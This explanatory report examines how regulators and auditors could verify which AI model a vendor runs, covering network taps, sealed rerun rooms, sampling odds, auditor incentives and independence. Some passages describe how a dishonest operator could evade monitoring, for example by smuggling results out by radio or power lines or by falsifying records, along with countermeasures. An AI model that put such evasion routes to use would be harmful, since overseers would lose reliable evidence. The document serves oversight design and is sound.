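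A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting chips in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

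The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. That is far below the tens of thousands of chips that Heim and colleagues associated with training a frontier model in 2024. Many data centre operators will therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers.

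The rule gives providers a reason to verify customers' identities and gives the government a way to cut off the supply of compute. But it concerns where a customer comes from, and doesn't require a provider to disclose which model OpenAI or the city's vendor is running, or whether the customer's safety claims are true.

### Recording the traffic

To find out which model produced an answer, a regulator needs evidence that providers don't normally collect. Two proposals describe how to get it without giving the regulator the company's secrets. Both are designs for treaties between rival governments, and nobody has built either system in full.

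The more detailed one is a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that researches risks from advanced AI. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would put a tap on the cables connecting a group of AI servers to the outside world. A tap is a device that copies everything passing through a cable. The system would work like this:

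1. The tap computes a hash of each small batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side.
2. The company running the servers keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it exactly, with a list of what each part contains.
3. Weeks or months later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The company feeds the matching traffic into a sealed group of computers in the same building, which confirm that it produces the same hashes.
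5. Those computers rerun the work with the declared model and compare the results.
6. Only the verdict leaves the building.

As in Godinot and colleagues' scheme, the vendor commits itself before it knows which records the inspectors will pick. But the tap records real use, so the vendor has no special audit interface to manipulate.

The tax register's replies would also cross the tapped cable, so the company would have to keep them. An auditor could then use them to rerun old decisions on an escrowed copy of the city's system.

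Neither side has to trust the other's computers. Cankaya calls for at least three separate sets of computers in the sealed room. Each side trusts one set and a third party trusts another, and nothing leaves the room until their answers agree. The company also gets a copy of every signal the tap sends out, so it can check that the tap is sending hashes and not customer data.

Small rounding differences between chips make it hard to reproduce the work exactly. Cankaya argues that a company can solve this by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it split the work between chips, and how many requests the model processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. So far Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction on Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model.

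A dishonest company might run undeclared work on the monitored machines and smuggle out the results by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya suggests filters and jamming to block these routes. The inspectors could also order the company to fill the machines' memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces at short notice. A machine secretly holding another model wouldn't have room for all the data. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours.

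Parts of the design already exist. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its trading network. But the paper lists basic unknowns, including what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre and how to install the taps securely. Cankaya calls it a working draft and asks experts to point out errors. The target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but this is not an estimate from a working system.

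The other proposal is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. It describes two ways to record commitments to what the servers are doing. One uses the secure enclaves built into some AI chips, and the other uses network devices much like Cankaya's. The checks would then run in a neutral data centre that the governments build and guard together. Cankaya prefers to keep the checks in the company's own building so that its secrets never leave, even in encrypted form.

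Harack and colleagues conclude that governments couldn't verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think network devices could be ready much sooner than new security features inside chips, perhaps within months of focused work, but they acknowledge many open questions about cost and difficulty.

A national regulator supervising one company could probably use a simpler arrangement. It has legal powers over the company, can send inspectors back whenever it likes, and might not need a third party's computers in the room. Most of the safeguards against leaks would have to stay, because the company would have the same secrets to protect.

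### How many records to check

Inspectors can't rerun everything, but checking a random sample can be enough. The formula behind the 3/*n* rule also gives their chance of catching a false record. If 1% of the records are false and the inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how the chance changes with the share of false records and the number of checks.

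| Share of false records | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 6% | 18% | 45% |

The total number of records barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Three hundred checks work about as well for a service with billions of users as for the city's 50,000 applications a year. Cankaya imagines a company with 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. If it set aside 100 chips, using zkLLM and a fairly small model, it could produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of one request in 1.6 million. A day without a failed proof would then show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% of the records were false.

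Sampling is much less effective against a vendor that rarely cheats. If the city's vendor falsified ten records out of 50,000, 300 checks would have a 6% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the inspectors would have to check about 13,000 records, more than a quarter of the total. Ten false records might be enough to hide a discriminatory gap in an audit, as in the earlier example of the vendor that removed flags from ten non-citizens.

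The calculation also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If rerunning the model exposes only half of the false records checked, the 95% falls to 78%. Someone other than the company also has to choose the sample, and the set of records they choose from has to be complete. The tap helps make it complete because it hashes everything on the cable, but it can't hash work done on machines the company never declared.

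Honest companies will fail some checks too. Suppose technical faults spoil one genuine record in 1,000. At 300 checks a day, the inspectors would see about nine false alarms a month. If they excused every mismatch as a fault, a company could pass off cheating as a fault, but treating every mismatch as fraud would make the system unworkable. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and to test the system first to learn how often faults occur.

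### How independent is the provider?

All this evidence is worth more if the company running the servers has no stake in the result, but at the frontier of AI it often does. Google and Meta train their models in their own data centres, so their usage records come from the developer rather than an independent source.

Some compute providers own part of an AI developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that the provider and developer then have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit when the developer makes rapid progress. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these ties in January 2024.

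A provider with no shares in a developer might still depend on it as a customer. If a cloud company earns €2 billion a year from one developer, an awkward report to a regulator could cost it far more than most fines. The city's vendor might spend only €50,000 a year on servers, so a large cloud company would have no reason to lie for it. The evidence is therefore likely to be most independent for small vendors and least so for the developers of the most powerful models, which were the reason for proposing the scheme.

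False usage records would be awkward to maintain, because the hours a provider reports should match its invoices, accounts and electricity bills. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, 50,000 chips need 70 megawatts, and the electricity supplier will have a record of that. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of chip sales, spot checks on providers, and protection for whistleblowers. They also raise the possibility of licensing providers and restricting the closest partnerships. For developers that own their data centres, regulators may have to inspect the buildings.

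Network taps would reduce inspectors' reliance on the provider's honesty, since the inspectors would get the hashes from their own device. They would still need access to the building to confirm that every cable had a tap.

A developer can also spread its work over several providers, so that none of them sees the whole. Heim and colleagues doubt that this would work for a frontier training run. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the reporting threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten large providers to stay below it at each one, and few companies can supply that many chips. For planning purposes, Harack and colleagues instead assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that assumption holds, providers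 would have to compare their records to detect such a run, which would be difficult because they are competitors and their customer data is confidential.

### Privacy and foreign servers

Even a fully independent provider is limited in what it can pass on. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' data except to keep the service running or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues reject giving providers general access to customers' code and data. One reason to avoid such access is that a hospital or a newspaper might stop using a cloud company that read its files on a regulator's behalf.

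Totals such as the number of chips and hours used are less sensitive, and privacy law protects people much more than companies. Still, a detailed record of a developer's computing could show competitors when the developer is about to release a model. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep the detailed records themselves and report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects customers but lets the provider decide what looks suspicious, which is a problem if the provider owns part of the customer.

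The city can avoid some of these difficulties by getting consent in advance. Its contract could require the vendor to authorise the cloud company to confirm facts directly to the city's auditor, such as which servers the system uses, where they are, and when the vendor installed new software. The cloud company might charge for this or refuse, so the city should ask it before signing the contract.

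Consent is harder to rely on when the servers are abroad, because two countries' laws can conflict. A 2018 US law lets American investigators obtain data that American cloud companies store overseas, while the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States because they didn't protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report to the government of an allied country where the customer is based, and the two governments could then exchange information. A developer could still avoid scrutiny by moving its work to a country outside any such agreement.

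### Questions the records can answer

A provider's ordinary records are good evidence of scale. They can show that a developer used far more computing power than it declared, or that a company kept thousands of chips busy while claiming to have paused a training run. They also give some evidence of continuity, such as whether a service stayed on the same machines between an audit and a disputed decision.

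A compute provider's electricity and billing records can't show that the vendor ran the declared model. For that, an auditor needs either an attestation from the hardware, or captured traffic and a trusted computer to rerun it on. The rerun has to cover the whole system, not only the weights. The vendor could lower the cut-off score, for example, without changing the weights, and the system's electricity use and cloud bill would stay almost the same.

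Bias and dishonesty are even harder to check, because a system can produce unfair or misleading answers while running as declared. Cankaya proposes letting AI agents in the sealed room read the captured traffic and look for prohibited uses, such as fraud. An auditor could in principle use the same room to compare flag rates for citizens and non-citizens. But someone would have to decide what counts as unfair treatment, and the traffic might not record everyone's citizenship.

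The traffic also shows only what happens inside the data centre. It can show that the system flagged a family on 3 March, but not whether the family had done anything wrong or how long they waited for their money. The city's caseworkers have that information.

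## Who chooses, pays and protects the auditor

Legal orders, enclaves and network taps make it harder for a vendor to hide evidence, but they don't help if the auditor has a reason to overlook it. Suppose an audit firm charges the city's vendor €100,000 a year and expects to keep the job for another four years if its reports cause no trouble. A harsh report would cost the firm €400,000 in future fees. If a lenient report carries a 5% risk of a €1 million penalty, its expected cost is €50,000. The firm can protect its income without lying, by choosing easier tests or accepting a weak explanation for a bad result.

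The prospect of other work for the same client adds to the pressure on auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research finding that financial auditors tended to do worse audits when the client had shown interest in buying other services from them. It concludes that companies should ideally neither select nor directly pay their own auditors. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) raises the same concern about the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a large platform could hire the accounting firm that already audits its finances. That firm might hesitate to publish a negative report on the platform's algorithms.

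### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on these incentives comes from factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

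Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central fund, initially 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
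- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

Late in the experiment, Duflo and colleagues also repeated the measurements, which they call back-checks, at some of the plants that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks showed 59% over it. The auditors had reported 73% of plants as just within the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range.

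Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better firms.

Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. But some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of the plants under the new arrangement just within the particle limit, while back-checks placed only 14% there.

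### What carries over to AI

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe its assigned auditor more safely if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win work through a reputation for leniency if they weren't assigned at random.

They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. The basic incentive probably does apply to AI, since auditors who depend on fees want clients to hire them again. Back-checks would be harder to adapt. An engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI has few agreed limits, and the vendor may have updated the system in the meantime. The city could preserve the audited version and have a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the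 tests. This would expose invented or careless results, but it wouldn't show whether the first auditor had chosen tests that were too easy.

Random assignment also requires enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment needed. Far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model in depth.

Gujarat's regulator also acted on evidence. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. An AI vendor would have less reason to fix its system if nobody acted on the auditor's findings. The new arrangement didn't make plants more likely to submit an audit, so paying auditors differently is no substitute for the power to compel access.

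### Who pays for AI audits now

Vendors, customers, donors and governments all pay for AI audits. Some evaluators, including the US contractor Booz Allen, charge clients to test AI systems. METR has accepted free credits from OpenAI but says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. Evaluators funded by grants don't need the vendor's money, but they are still constrained by the donor's priorities. For example, a donor worried about biological weapons may have no interest in auditing AI systems used for housing benefits.

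Public budgets pay for CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even the most basic audit of a frontier AI system could cost $300,000 to $600,000. CAISI's $15 million would cover 25 to 50 such audits a year if the center did nothing else.

If the city chose and paid the auditor, it would have a conflict of interest too. It bought the system, and its officials may not want to learn that they have been investigating the wrong families. It would be better for an ombudsman or a national audit office to appoint the auditor.

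### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The employer hires the auditor, although according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), the auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a financial interest in a company that does.

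The audit has to report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 60 of 120 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50, or 0.84. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. If another 40 women left the question about sex blank and eight of them advanced, counting them as women would lower the ratio to about 0.71.

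Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that missing data of this kind could often hide a ratio below 0.8. The city had no public register of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500 list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only some kinds of software and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs counts.

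An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues cite found that 96% of the ratios in 13 published reports were above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

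These findings show that a rule requiring independence achieves little if the authority barely checks the results. They don't establish whether New York's auditors were lenient, because nobody repeated their tests the way the engineers did in Gujarat. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

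### Proposed rules for independence

Brundage and colleagues attach stricter independence rules to the higher of their four audit grades, which they call AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time and access | What it could miss | Independence rules | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
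| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, documents and interviews | Sophisticated fraud, undisclosed training runs | Cooling-off periods between jobs, varied sources of income, disclosed terms | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | The audited company can't be the source of payment | Several million dollars a year |
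| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The audited company could therefore still pay for every audit they considered feasible. This seems too lax, since Gujarat paid auditors from a central fund in 2009 without any new technology. Brundage and colleagues do call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

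They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees US accounting firms. It could serve the same purpose as the back-checks in Gujarat. If 100 cities each paid €5,000 into a fund every year, the fund would have €500,000 a year to hire auditors chosen at random and have others repeat some of their tests.

Evaluators themselves have set out what they want from AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions:

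- Evaluators keep editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the company.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to limited, temporary redactions.
- Companies can't retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive a dispute.
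- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

The letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, but not an ordinary fee from the company. It also leaves the company to choose its evaluators, who could still be lenient in the hope of another contract. Some signatories work for organisations that would do these evaluations. They know what obstructs the work, but they also have an interest in how companies pay for it.

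Protection against retaliation matters even for a small audit. The city could put the whole fee into a separate account before the work starts, so that neither the vendor nor an embarrassed official could withhold it because of the conclusions.

The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and says its views may still change. A public score would make it harder for a company to rely on an unqualified or friendly evaluator. But if the company could choose among high scorers, it could still pick the one least likely to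 cause trouble.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make outside evaluations useful now that companies have promised access. An evaluator with full access to a company's office and systems could still investigate the wrong question. Readers of an evaluation need to know which claim the evaluator tested, what result would have counted against it, and whether anyone could repeat the work.

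### A small field with close ties

Governments could employ auditors themselves so that the auditors don't depend on vendors' fees. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries and recommends that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need grey- or white-box access. Private firms could do black-box tests and check companies' security and management under public supervision. By the paper's rough estimate, a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of public staff. That is far more than the AI Office's evaluation unit had in August 2026.

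People with the skills to audit an AI company have often worked there or know people who do. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

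Critics have also objected to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. That worry could make an evaluator too quick to see danger, while hoping for a job at an AI company could make one too slow to see it. Neither bias shows that a particular finding is wrong, but readers should know about both.

Cooling-off periods would reduce some of these conflicts, but they would also keep experienced people out of a field that already has too few. A reasonable compromise might be to let former employees advise on how a company's systems work and have someone without recent ties to the company write the conclusions.

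### Staff who talk to outsiders

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry.

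OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October the company called their conduct a "significant breach of trust" and said it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports.

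The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny mishandling sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, they write that they followed the working norms of the time and that OpenAI had encouraged staff to draw on independent safety organisations. They also say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules are.

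Outsiders have had little basis for deciding who is right. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* on 5 October that it wasn't yet known exactly what the researchers had shared or with whom. Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company has good reason to protect. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a written rule that managers had rarely enforced.

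The law probably wouldn't protect the researchers even if they had acted for good reasons. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, wrote on X that California generally protects whistleblowers who report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. Nolan quotes him saying the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. If it did, an employee could pass trade secrets to any group that claimed to work on safety.

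Legislators could extend the protection only to accredited evaluators who have a duty of confidentiality, and only for information relevant to their audit. An employee could then, without first asking a manager, tell an embedded evaluator that a monitoring system had been off for a week. Until the law changes, companies could give staff a written list of what they may discuss with evaluators. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected reporting channels and rewards for employees who reveal missing evidence.

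The city could make its vendor promise not to punish employees who answer the auditor's questions. It should make the same promise to its own caseworkers, who may be the first to notice that the system is flagging the wrong families.
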